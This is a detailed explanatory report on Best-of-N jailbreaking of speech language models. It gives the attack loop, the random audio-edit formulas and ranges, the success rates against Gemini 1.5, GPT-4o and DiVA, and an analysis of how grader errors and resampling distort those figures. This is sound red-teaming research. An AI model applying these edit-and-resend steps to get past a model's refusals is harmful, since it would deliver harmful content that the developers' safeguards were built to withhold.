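# Best-of-N attacks with random audio edits against speech language models

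## What are speech language models, and what is a Best-of-N attack on them?

A Best-of-N attack is a way to get an AI model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In the audio form, the attacker repeatedly sends a voice-capable model the same spoken request, randomly changing the recording's speed, pitch, volume and background sound each time, until the model answers one of the copies. N is the number of copies the attacker may try.

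Suppose a person plays a recording of a harmful request to a voice assistant, which refuses. A short program then makes a copy that runs slightly faster, sits two semitones lower and has faint music behind it. The assistant refuses that too, so the program keeps making copies, drawing new random values for the edits each time. The wording stays the same, and a person would still recognise the request in most copies. The assistant might finally answer the 212th copy. The attacker keeps that answer and discards the earlier refusals.

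A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Best-of-N is a black-box jailbreaking attack, meaning the attacker only sends inputs and reads outputs, with no access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or to the probabilities it computes. An ordinary paying customer has the same access. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and got harmful answers to between 59% and 87% of its test requests, depending on the speech model.

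### From sound to answer

A speech language model is a language model that takes recorded or live speech and answers in text or speech. Hughes and colleagues call these models "audio language models", while Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* that researchers use "spoken language model" for several different kinds of system. The kind most relevant to this report is an existing text model with audio components attached in front of it.

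Such a model has three parts. An audio encoder takes the waveform, a long list of loudness readings, and turns it into a shorter sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers describing the sound at each moment. An adapter converts those vectors into the form in which the language model normally receives words. The language model then processes them together with any written instructions and produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Arora and colleagues write this, in slightly simplified notation, as

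t′ = Seq(Adp(Enc(x)), text)

where x is the waveform, Enc the encoder, Adp the adapter, Seq the language model and t′ the next token. The model appends t′ to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

DiVA is the only open model among the four speech models that Hughes and colleagues attacked. In *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (2024), Held, Li and colleagues built it from the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and Llama 3, a text model from Meta. The encoder measures the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands and outputs one vector for every 40 milliseconds. People speak roughly one syllable every 150 milliseconds, so a five-second request becomes 125 vectors for about 33 syllables. The adapter condenses these into a fixed number of word-like vectors and passes them to Llama 3. The survey *Towards General Auditory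 Intelligence* (2025) describes other designs that have a second encoder for non-speech sounds.

OpenAI has not made public how sound enters GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states that a single neural network, trained end to end, processes text, images and audio, but gives no further detail of the audio design. Hughes and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4o uses the usual type of encoder and adapter or turns sound into discrete audio tokens, which the model would handle much as it handles words. Their tests suggested that it uses voice activity detection, a component that picks out speech and limits how much other sound gets through. Any explanation of the attack on GPT-4o that depends on the model's internal design is therefore conjecture.

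### The contrast with a transcription pipeline

The older way to build a voice assistant is a pipeline, or cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text model answers it, and a synthesiser speaks the answer. According to *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), OpenAI moved away from this design because running the stages in series added delay and the transcript left out cues such as tone and pacing.

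The same loss of information gives a pipeline some protection against edited audio. Its language model receives only the transcript, so edits matter only where they cause a transcription error. If two hundred edited copies of a recording produce the same transcript, the model gets the same text two hundred times. A speech language model receives the altered sound itself, so every copy is a somewhat different input.

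That contrast is less sharp in practice. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) paired Whisper with the text model used in each of three open speech models and compared the answers item by item. Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama 3.1, agreed almost completely with its matching pipeline when sorting news stories by topic (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa could also recover words of the transcript from the internal states of speech models. Qwen2-Audio, from Alibaba, agreed much less with its pipeline, with a kappa of 0.54 on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

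The difference reappeared when noise was added. With a babble of other voices as loud as the speaker, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 percentage points of accuracy on that positive-or-negative task, while a Whisper pipeline lost 2.6. A speech language model can therefore behave like a pipeline on clean recordings and still be more sensitive to the sounds around the words. Billa measured classification and question answering, not refusals, so the result is only indirect evidence about the attack.

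Companies have released newer speech models since the first experiments. *From Text to Voice* (2026) covers Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live and GPT-Realtime-1.5, an update of the GPT-4o voice model. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's voice mode around GPT-Live-1, which takes in and produces sound at the same time and passes harder questions to a separate reasoning model.

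### Refusal training

Developers teach language models to decline harmful requests, usually by further training them on human or automated judgements of which answers are better. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, describe the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. They distinguish this from filters, which sit outside the model and check its inputs or outputs. Training makes a model much more likely to refuse a harmful request, but does not guarantee that it will.

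Much of that teaching happens in text, and developers count on it carrying over to speech. Held and colleagues did so explicitly when they trained DiVA on about 3,500 hours of transcribed recordings, so that its response to a recording would match Llama 3's response to the transcript. They aimed to transfer the harmless behaviour Llama 3 already had. They also warned that even minor differences in the vectors entering a language model can change its behaviour significantly, and random audio edits exploit this sensitivity.

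The transfer works well on ordinary speech. OpenAI converted its written safety tests into synthetic speech and scored GPT-4o's answers as "not unsafe" at a rate of 0.93, compared with 0.95 for the same tests in text. In the tests for *VoxSafeBench* (2026), leading models also refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but their safeguards weakened when the words alone sounded harmless and the danger came from the voice or the setting.

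In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that its tests with synthetic speech might not capture conditions such as background noise and cross-talk. It also noted anecdotal evidence that poor-quality audio, background noise and echoes reduced GPT-4o's safety robustness. Four months later, Hughes and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit such changes by trying thousands of them.

### Why the same request gets different answers

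At each step a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) sets out for a model with an encoder and adapter. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

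pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In an invented example, a reply can begin with only two tokens. At temperature 1, the token that begins a refusal has probability 0.98 and the token that begins a compliant answer has probability 0.02. Someone who sends the same recording fifty times will get, on average, one reply that begins as an answer. Because each token influences the next, a reply that begins that way will often continue that way. Halving the temperature squares the odds of a refusal opening, from 49 to 1 up to 2,401 to 1, and its probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0.

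Hughes and colleagues ran their main experiments at temperature 1. They found that the commercial services' outputs also varied at temperature 0, and attributed this to tiny rounding differences and to computation being spread over many machines.

The recording is the other, larger source of variety. A written sentence of a given length has a finite number of possible spellings, but speed, pitch and loudness vary continuously, so a speaker can make the same request in what Hughes and colleagues call "effectively infinitely many" ways. The number of possible digital recordings is finite but enormous. Five seconds of 16-bit sound at 16,000 readings per second allow 65,536 to the power of 80,000 different files, a number with about 385,000 digits. Nearly all are hiss, but the ones that a listener would hear as one particular sentence are still far too many for a developer to include in training.

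Each edited copy has its own chance of getting an answer. The attacker sends a new copy every time, which varies that chance and also gets a new random sample of the model's output.

### Where the method came from

Hughes and colleagues found the method while red-teaming speech models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. The leading commercial models gave no access to their internals and held up well against simpler attacks, such as changing one property of a recording at a time. Most earlier work on attacking speech models had used unedited audio of harmful requests, although one group had already tried adding noise.

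The team included researchers from the speech-recognition company Speechmatics, the AI developer Anthropic and several universities. Before publishing, they disclosed the weakness to other AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Hughes and colleagues posted the paper on 4 December 2024 and revised it two weeks later. The final version, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It has an additional author, Arushi Somani, and the systems it covers include OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

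The attack began with audio but also worked on text and images. For written requests, the program scrambles letters inside words, capitalises letters at random and alters a few characters. For models that accept images, it draws the request as text in random fonts, sizes, colours and positions over a patchwork of coloured blocks.

### HarmBench and the attack success rate

The test requests come from HarmBench, a public collection that Mazeika and colleagues built because earlier jailbreak studies had each used their own requests and scoring, so their results could not be compared. They summarised the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies, hand-wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms, and removed or altered those that many people might make for good reasons. The collection has 510 requests: 200 "standard" ones that make sense on their own, 100 for copyrighted text,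 100 that come with a passage of context and 110 that come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues reserved 100 for developing attacks and defences and 410 for testing. Hughes and colleagues had people read aloud the 159 standard requests in the test portion.

This choice leaves out the requests with context, on which Mazeika and colleagues found considerably higher success rates for text attacks. The standard requests are modeled on older collections such as AdvBench. When one of the HarmBench team searched Google, they found answers to half of 20 AdvBench requests but to none of 20 requests with context. A successful attack on a standard request therefore shows that the model failed to refuse, but is weaker evidence that the attacker learned anything new.

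HarmBench also supplied the usual measure, the attack success rate, but Hughes and colleagues changed its meaning. For Mazeika and colleagues it is the share of attempts that succeed, and they assume a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. In Best-of-N work it is the share of requests that the model answers harmfully at least once within N tries:

attack success rate at N = (number of requests with nᵢ ≤ N) / 159

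Here nᵢ is the number of tries it takes for request i to first succeed. A try succeeds if a grader, which can be a model or a person, judges the answer to be harmful compliance. Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4o grade every answer, then checked the apparent successes by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even if it was incomplete.

The two definitions can give very different figures for the same events. Suppose an attacker tries each of the 159 requests 1,000 times, and 80 of the requests succeed exactly once. The success rate is 80 out of 159,000 (0.05%) when counted by attempt, but 80 out of 159 (50%) under the Best-of-N definition. The Best-of-N rate never falls as N grows, so it means little without the value of N.

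## How does one run of the attack work?

A run of the attack handles one request. It ends at the first successful try, numbered nᵢ, or after N failed tries. Hughes and colleagues set N to 7,200 for audio. With a five-second recording, one run uses up to ten hours of audio, and attacking all 159 requests takes up to 1.14 million calls to a single model.

Voice actors recruited through the data company Surge AI read the requests aloud. The program then repeats these steps for each recording:

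1. It draws six random numbers, which together define an edit.
2. It applies the edit to the original recording to make a new copy.
3. It sends the copy to the speech language model, set to temperature 1, and collects an answer of at most 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.
4. It passes the written request and the answer to the grader, GPT-4o.
5. If the grader flags the answer and the answer also passes a few mechanical checks, the run stops. Otherwise the program goes back to step 1, unless it has used up its N tries.

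Each edited copy is made from the original recording, so the edits do not accumulate from one try to the next. OpenAI's voice service returns both speech and text, and Hughes and colleagues graded only the text.

### The six components of an edit

An edit changes the speed, pitch and volume of the recording and adds three background sounds: another person speaking, a noise and a piece of music. For each of these six components the program draws a number x from a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0. The six draws are independent. Hughes and colleagues tried several widths for the curve and settled on a standard deviation of 0.25, which means that about two thirds of draws fall between −0.25 and 0.25. They convert x into a setting as follows:

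speed = 2^(1.5x) times normal

pitch shift = 2000x cents, where 100 cents is one semitone

volume = 10^(3x) times the original

signal-to-noise ratio = 20x + 10 decibels, drawn separately for each background sound

These formulas give the published ranges when x is between −1 and 1. The paper rounds the speed range to between a third and three times normal. The table lists the components in the order the program applies them. The last two columns show an invented draw of typical size.

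| Component | Range for x from −1 to 1 | Middle two thirds of draws | Example x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.35 to 2.83 times | 0.77 to 1.30 times | 0.20 | 1.23 times |
| Pitch | 20 semitones down to 20 up | 5 down to 5 up | −0.20 | 4 semitones down |
| Background speech | −10 to 30 dB | 5 to 15 dB | 0.10 | 12 dB |
| Background noise | −10 to 30 dB | 5 to 15 dB | −0.15 | 7 dB |
| Volume | 0.001 to 1,000 times | 0.18 to 5.6 times | −0.20 | 0.25 times |
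| Background music | −10 to 30 dB | 5 to 15 dB | 0.30 | 16 dB |

This edit shortens a five-second request to about four seconds, makes the voice deeper and quieter, and adds a second speaker, a noise and some music in the background. A listener would notice something wrong with the recording but could probably still follow the request.

A value of 1 or −1 is four standard deviations from the centre, and only about one draw in 16,000 falls that far out. A full run of 7,200 tries will therefore probably never play the request at a third of its speed or at nearly triple. Most edits still contain something unusual, because each has six components. In about one edit in ten, all six are within one standard deviation of the centre. In about one in four, at least one component is more than two standard deviations out, which for speed means slower than 0.59 times normal or faster than 1.68.

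A value of x = 0, the centre of the bell curve, leaves speed, pitch and volume unchanged. For the background sounds it gives 10 dB, at which all three are present, so in practice the loop never sends the plain recording.

The order of the steps affects the result. The speed and pitch changes come first, so they alter only the voice making the request, not the background sounds. The volume change comes fifth and scales the voice, the second speaker and the noise together, which preserves the balance between them. The program adds the music last. Hughes and colleagues used this order throughout and did not test any other, so their results don't show how much the order matters.

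Hughes and colleagues also used the same three background recordings in every edit and varied only their loudness. The recordings came from MUSAN, a public collection of music, speech and noise. Keeping them fixed let the researchers describe each edit with six numbers and look for patterns in the edits that worked. An attacker who isn't looking for such patterns could draw recordings from the whole collection, which they suggest as a way to improve the attack.

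### Which way the decibels run

A signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the wanted sound with the power of the background sound. By the usual convention, the two are equal at 0 dB, the wanted sound has ten times the power of the background at 10 dB, and it has a tenth of the power at −10 dB.

Hughes and colleagues describe the decibel scale for added noise in opposite directions in two appendices. They write in the appendix with the sampling formula that the noise is inaudible at −10 dB and dominates the recording at 30 dB. They write in the appendix with tests of single components that the background almost completely covers the request at −25 dB and that the recording sounds like the original at 25 dB. Only the second description follows the convention that higher values mean quieter noise.

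The difference matters because the typical edit is at 10 dB. Each background sound has a tenth of the voice's power on the usual reading, and the voice has about three times the power of all three sounds combined. On the reversed reading, each background sound has ten times the voice's power, and a listener would struggle to make out the request. Hughes and colleagues meant their edits to leave the request intelligible, so the usual reading is much more likely, and the first description is probably a mistake.

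### Does each copy still contain the request?

Hughes and colleagues relied on their choice of ranges to keep the request recognisable. They don't describe checking individual copies, and with 7,200 draws some must be badly garbled. A garbled copy usually wastes a try, since a model that cannot make out the request is unlikely to give a harmful answer.

A later version of the loop does include a check. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked ten open speech models with synthetic recordings of 100 harmful requests, allowing only 20 tries per request. The first try used the unedited recording, and the other 19 used settings drawn at random from fixed menus, which offer about 56 million combinations. Besides speed, pitch, volume and noise, the menus include echo, added silence, filters that cut high or low frequencies, and the kind of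 compression used in phone calls and music files.

Feng and colleagues tested each edited copy by having Whisper transcribe it. If Whisper got more than a quarter of the words wrong in any copy, they made a new base recording and started again. Few copies came near that limit. In a trial on 160 edited recordings, Whisper got an average of 1.9% of words wrong.

Their edits are also milder. The options for speed run from 0.80 to 1.25 times normal, those for pitch cover about three semitones in either direction, and those for volume go from a quarter of the original to double. All of these settings fall within the middle two thirds of the range Hughes and colleagues drew from. The models in this version always chose the most probable next token, so resending the same recording would have gained the attacker almost nothing. Both groups call their method Best-of-N, but a model that resists 20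 mild edits might still fail against thousands of stronger ones.

### When the loop stops

The grader follows HarmBench's instructions for judging answers, but it sometimes marks useless answers as successes. The loop stops at the first success, so the attacker loses the remaining tries after a false alarm. If a person later overturns the verdict, the request counts as a failure.

Hughes and colleagues found that the false alarms followed a few patterns and added a rule for each. An answer must be longer than 50 words, since shorter ones rarely held enough detail to be harmful. This rule also removes most answers in the wrong language, such as the model's occasional replies in Filipino, because they were nearly always short. An answer must also differ from the request by more than eight words, which excludes replies that only repeat or reword it. The last rule excludes answers containing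 certain phrases that show the model trying to decode a hidden message in the input instead of carrying out the request.

If an answer breaks any of these rules, the loop continues as if the model had refused. The length rule can therefore discard a success, such as a harmful answer of 40 words. The limit of 200 tokens cuts off long answers, so the grader often judges only the beginning of the full answer.

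### Random tries compared with optimised attacks

The program doesn't use the model's earlier answers to choose the next edit, even when the model began to comply and then stopped. It draws the 5,000th edit from the same bell curve as the first.

The attack is easy to run because no edit depends on the answers before it, so the tries can go out in any order or all at once. This also let Hughes and colleagues run the loop just once for each request and reshuffle the recorded tries to simulate 100 runs, which took less work than running it 100 times.

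Most other work on altered audio does use what the model returns. Feng and colleagues separate attacks that apply ordinary sound processing, such as changing the speed, from attacks that optimise the waveform against a particular model. The most direct optimisation uses gradients. For each of the thousands of loudness readings in a recording, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering it slightly would make a compliant answer more likely. The attacker then shifts every reading a little in the direction that helps and repeats the calculation. The resulting changes can be too faint for a person to hear. The calculation requires the model's weights, so an attacker can run it on an open model such as DiVA but not directly on GPT-4o or Gemini.

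An attacker can also optimise using the answers alone. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreak*, did this with seven kinds of audio change, several of them close to the components of a Best-of-N edit. Their program searches over two numbers, one for the combination of changes and one for their strength. After each answer it measures how closely the wording resembles a set of stock refusals. A method called Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to estimate which settings would bring the resemblance down, and the program tries those next. Song and colleagues also capped the strength of each change at the point where human judges found that the meaning began to slip. (They describe Best-of-N as working purely on text, which is a mistake.)

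The search reduced refusals. Song and colleagues started from recordings of requests already worded as jailbreaks, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. By that count, success rose from 23.5% to 31.4% on GPT-4o and from 61.1% to 73.7% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the share of answers that broke the usage policy fell on all five models they compared, including a drop from 35.0% to 24.9% on GPT-4o. The program had optimised for answers that did not sound like refusals, and many of those were evidently not harmful either. Best-of-N avoids this problem because its loop stops only when the grader finds harmful content, although it depends on the grader being right.

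Before Hughes and colleagues found Best-of-N, they also tried to optimise an edit by building it up one change at a time. In each round, their program tested a batch of random changes on 60 recordings and kept the one that raised the success rate most. The success rate on those recordings rose moderately and levelled off after 12 rounds. The finished edit did not improve the success rate on recordings that the search had not used.

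The researchers also tried CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm. Like Best-of-N, it draws edits from a bell curve, but after each round it moves and reshapes the curve to favour the edits that did best. The success rate showed no lasting rise, even on borderline requests that the model already answered about half the time.

Both of these searches were for one edit that would work on many requests. That is harder than Best-of-N's task, which requires only one edited copy of each recording to succeed. Their failure therefore leaves open whether an optimiser working on a single request could succeed in fewer tries than random sampling. Hughes and colleagues call the CMA-ES results preliminary and think the algorithm might do better with access to the model's token probabilities. A refusal that was nearly an answer would then score differently from a firm one, whereas the grader gives both the same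 verdict.

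## How often did it succeed on Gemini and GPT-4o, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Using up to 7,200 edited copies of each of 159 requests, Hughes and colleagues got harmful answers to 59% of the requests (94) from Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% from GPT-4o and 87% from DiVA. They accessed GPT-4o through OpenAI's Realtime API, the developer service behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode.

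Resending the unedited recordings worked much less often. On the Gemini models, combining the edits with a second jailbreak technique raised the success rate and cut the number of tries needed.

Google and OpenAI have since replaced all three commercial models, so these results are historical. Evidence on other speech models comes from separate tests, such as those by Feng and colleagues.

By N = 6,000, the success rate had already reached 59.1% on Gemini Pro and 70.4% on Gemini Flash, and the final 1,200 tries succeeded on at most about one more request for each model.

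The introduction to the 2024 paper gives a success rate of 72% for GPT-4o, and the results section gives 71%. Rounding may explain the difference, since 114 successes out of 159 requests is 71.7%. In a separate test of single edits, Hughes and colleagues could try only 74 of the requests on GPT-4o because OpenAI limited how fast they could send them. If the same limit applied to the main experiment, 53 successes out of 74 would give 71.6%. But they describe the main experiment as using all 159 requests, so rounding is the more likely explanation. The abstract of the NeurIPS version repeats the main text results but doesn't settle the question because it has no audio rates.

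The success rates come from only 159 requests. If these were a random sample from a large pool of similar requests, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 8 percentage points either way for Gemini Pro's 59% and about 7 for Gemini Flash's 71%. The rates for GPT-4o and Gemini Flash are too close to rank the two models. Because the requests were not a random sample, the rates on other kinds of request could differ by more than these margins.

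### Audio compared with text and images

The table compares the audio success rates with those that Hughes and colleagues got with the text and image versions of the attack, all at N = 7,200.

| Model | Audio | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | 48% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 87% | 56% |

The attack succeeded more often with audio than with text on both Gemini 1.5 models, by 10 or 11 percentage points, but less often on GPT-4o, by 16 points.

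The edits differ as well as the kind of input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of input type. Nobody can say how much background noise is equivalent to how much letter scrambling, and if one set of edits is stronger, it will produce a gap even on a model that refuses equally well in both forms. GPT-4o's audio result also comes from the Realtime API, a separate service from the one that handles text and images.

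In a different experiment on the Gemini models, Hughes and colleagues had a program write 164 prefixes, passages placed before a request to make the model less likely to refuse. They tested each one both typed and read aloud by a synthetic voice. On Gemini Flash, the average prefix got harmful answers to 33.8% of requests when spoken and 5.4% when typed, and 161 of the 164 worked better spoken. On Gemini Pro, the averages were 5.8% and 1.4%, and 129 worked better spoken.

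The program developed the prefixes against Gemini Flash, partly in audio, which may have favoured speech. Even so, a gap this wide with identical wording suggests more strongly than the table does that Gemini 1.5 had weaker safeguards for speech. The researchers looked for features of the prefixes that would explain the gap, such as length and topic, and found none.

### What the success rates count

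Hughes and colleagues turned off the optional safety filter in Google's Gemini API, arguing that an attacker would do the same. That is reasonable for an attacker who has an API account and controls the settings, but someone attacking a finished app cannot turn off a filter that the developer has left on. The Gemini rates therefore reflect only the model's own refusals, without the filter that some products would have had.

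The rule for success was also generous. The researchers counted an incomplete answer if it contained relevant information, because even a fragment of harmful information might be useful to someone. They describe most successful answers as comprehensive, but don't give a separate rate for complete answers. Answers were capped at about 150 words, so few could have been very detailed.

An answer can also be relevant to a harmful request but inaccurate, with instructions that wouldn't work. An attacker would therefore probably have obtained something usable from Gemini Pro on fewer than 59% of requests.

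### Averaging over simulated runs

Hughes and colleagues also plotted the success rate at every N up to 7,200. The curve from a single run depends partly on luck, because a request that succeeded on try 212 might have succeeded on try 30 with different random edits.

To even out the luck, they reshuffled the recorded tries into simulated runs, a statistical method called bootstrapping. It worked as follows:

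1. For each request, the program took the record of failed and successful tries from the real run.
2. It drew tries from that record in random order, without putting any back, until it drew a success or reached N.
3. It calculated the share of the 159 requests that had succeeded by then.
4. It repeated this 100 times. The plotted curve is the average, and the error bars show the standard deviation.

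A real run stops at its first success, so the record of a request that took 212 tries holds 211 failures and one success. After reshuffling, the success is equally likely to be in any of the 212 positions. The chance that it falls within the first N tries is N/212, or 1 once N reaches 212. Averaged over all the requests, the simulated curve is therefore

simulated success rate at N = (1/159) × Σ min(1, N/nᵢ)

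where the sum covers the requests that succeeded and nᵢ is the number of tries each one took in the real run.

At N = 7,200 every term in the sum equals 1, so the final rates are simple counts and reshuffling does not affect them. At smaller N the simulated curve is too high, because reshuffling can only move a success earlier or leave it where it was, whereas in a true repeat of the attack some requests would take more tries than before and others fewer. For example, a request that took 7,000 tries adds a seventh of a success to the simulated curve at N = 1,000 but nothing to the real one.

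The size of this error depends on how the number of tries needed to succeed varies across requests. Hughes and colleagues found that these numbers were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with about as many requests succeeding between tries 10 and 100 as between tries 100 and 1,000. If that held exactly for Gemini Pro, the simulated curve would be between six and seven percentage points too high at N = 100, and the error would fall to zero by N = 7,200. Claims about how quickly the attack succeeds are therefore less reliable than the final success rates.

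The error bars show the effect of the order of the tries, but not the uncertainty from having only 159 requests and one real run. On Gemini Pro, every simulated run ends with the same 94 successes, so the bars shrink to zero at the right-hand end of the curve.

The researchers repeated the text attack on GPT-4o Mini a few times with new random edits, and much the same requests were hard each time. The rank correlations between runs were 0.78 and 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. This suggests a second audio run would also have produced a broadly similar result, though some of the requests that took thousands of tries might have failed.

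Hughes and colleagues went on to fit a power law to the averaged curves, a description that *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes.

### A rare grading error, repeated 7,200 times

The grader judges every answer in a run, so even a tiny error rate can distort the result. Suppose a model refuses all N tries at a request, and the grader mistakes a refusal for a harmful answer with probability f. The chance of at least one false alarm is

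1 − (1 − f)^N

If the grader wrongly marks one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, each request has a 51% chance of at least one false success in 7,200 tries. About 82 of the 159 requests would then appear to succeed against a model that had never given a harmful answer. The attack's 59% success rate on Gemini Pro corresponds to 94 requests.

| Grader's false alarms | Falsely successful at N = 100 | At N = 1,000 | At N = 7,200 |
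|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 51% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

It is very hard to show that a grader is accurate enough. If it makes no mistakes on 1,000 refusals, a researcher can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, nearly every request would appear to succeed long before try 7,200, even if the model refused every time. Keeping false successes below 1% of requests requires fewer than one error in about 700,000 refusals.

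The calculation assumes that the grader is equally likely to misclassify every refusal. But a flat refusal is easy to recognise, and the grader's mistakes in the 2024 experiments were mostly on odd answers, many of which the loop's mechanical checks catch. The actual false-alarm rate therefore varies between requests, depending on how often the edits make the model give an odd answer.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same problem in programming. They had language models write at least 200 solutions to each task in a standard collection and accepted the first one that passed a short set of tests. They then ran a longer set of tests to check whether the accepted program was correct.

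The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, even though the attempts are independent and later ones are no worse. This happened because models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts. The later attempts all go to hard tasks, where models are more likely to produce a wrong program that passes the tests.

The same reasoning applies to a Best-of-N attack. If each try has probability p of producing a harmful answer and probability f of producing a false alarm, the chance that the first flagged answer is genuine is

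p / (p + f)

If one try in 10,000 produces a false alarm, the first flagged answer is a real success 99% of the time for a request with a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding on each try. This falls to 50% for a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance, and to 9% at 1 in 100,000. These percentages don't depend on N, the number of tries allowed, so a larger N doesn't make a flagged answer more trustworthy. Stroebl and colleagues reach the same conclusion about programs, where false positives limit accuracy no matter how many attempts a model makes. They tested only programming, but they point out that the mathematics holds in any field.

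False alarms therefore distort results most on the models that refuse most reliably, because genuine successes are rare there while the grader may make just as many mistakes. Of the four speech models, an unchecked grader would probably have exaggerated the success rate most for Gemini Pro and least for DiVA.

### What checking by hand repairs

Hughes and colleagues cite this work as a reason for reviewing every flagged answer themselves. This was manageable because each run stops at its first flag, so they had at most 159 answers to read per model. For the example model that never gives a harmful answer, they would reject all 82 false alarms, and the success rate would correctly fall from 51% to zero.

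Checking results by hand afterwards cannot restore the tries lost when a false alarm ends the attack early. Suppose each try at a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a genuine success and the same chance of a false alarm. With a perfect grader, the attack would succeed within 7,200 tries 51% of the time. With the imperfect grader and a hand check, it would succeed only 38% of the time, because a false alarm often comes first.

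This effect is visible in the published text results, where the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off at large N, as if the attack had reached a limit. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the answers they reclassified as failures, and suggest resuming such runs from where they stopped.

Reviewers also never see the harmful answers that the grader misses. A single miss usually wastes only one try, since the grader may catch a harmful answer to a later copy. But if the grader always misses the kind of answer a request produces, that request can never count as a success. The loop's length rule can likewise keep a request from counting if the model tends to answer it briefly.

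Both of these errors make the reviewed rates too low. The rates could still be too high if the reviewers were too lenient, which their rule on incomplete answers made possible. However, grading mistakes by GPT-4o are unlikely to have inflated the final audio rates.

### A later audit of automated graders

Many studies of jailbreaks rely on an automated grader without a full check by hand. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how reliable such graders are. The researchers attacked four open text models in several ways, including a text version of Best-of-N with up to 10,000 tries per request. People then labeled more than 6,000 of the answers that one automated grader had flagged as harmful. Four other automated graders judged a set of these answers, half of which people had labeled harmful, and were right only slightly more often than chance.

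This result means that once one grader has flagged an answer, the others are little help in deciding whether the flag is correct. It doesn't mean that graders are wrong about half of all answers, because the test left out the ordinary refusals that the first grader had recognised. Flagged answers are the ones that matter for Best-of-N, because each run ends on one. Agreement between several graders didn't solve the problem, since on some requests they were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

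The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that people judged harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The other attacks made fewer tries, so there were fewer chances for the grader to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If one in five flagged answers to a request is genuine, the first has a 20% chance of being a real success, while ten have an 89% chance of including at least one, assuming the errors are independent. Someone would still have to read the answers to find the real ones, but this would also recover many of the successes that the 2024 experiments lost by stopping early.

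Longer runs cost more, and much of the extra money would go to grading. In the text experiments by Hughes and colleagues, grading with GPT-4o made up 95% of the cost of attacking the cheaper models.

The audit doesn't show that the 2024 audio rates are inflated, because it covered text attacks on open models, used different graders, and found inflation in rates that no one had checked by hand. But it does suggest that comparing the audio rates with later ones that rely on a grader alone is risky. A newer model with an unreviewed rate of 80% may still be harder to jailbreak than Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose reviewed rate was 59%.

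## Are the audio edits needed, or would asking again do as well?

A Best-of-N attack depends on randomness in both the model's choice of words and the edits to the recording. If the model's randomness were enough, an attacker could skip the edits and keep resending the original.

### Resending the unedited recording

Hughes and colleagues tested this by resending each of the 159 unedited recordings 500 times at temperature 1. Some requests eventually got a harmful answer, but edits worked much better. At N = 500, the edited attack's success rate was 3 times that of resending on GPT-4o and 4.75 times on Gemini Pro. Edits also had higher success rates on Gemini Flash and DiVA, and in the text and image versions of the attack. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resending a plain picture of the request never got a harmful answer.

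The paper reports these audio results only as multiples, but its final success rates put an upper limit on how often resending worked. The edited attack reached 59% on Gemini Pro after 7,200 tries, so its rate after 500 was no higher. Given the reported multiple, resending worked on at most 12% of requests. The same calculation gives at most 24% for GPT-4o.

The multiples are probably somewhat too high. The edited rate at N = 500 seems to come from the reshuffled curve of the 7,200-try run, which is too high before its end. The baseline stopped at 500 tries, so its rate there is not inflated in this way. If Gemini Pro's successes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, correcting for this would lower its multiple from 4.75 to about 4. That is still a large advantage, and the edited curves were also steeper, so further resending was not closing the gap.

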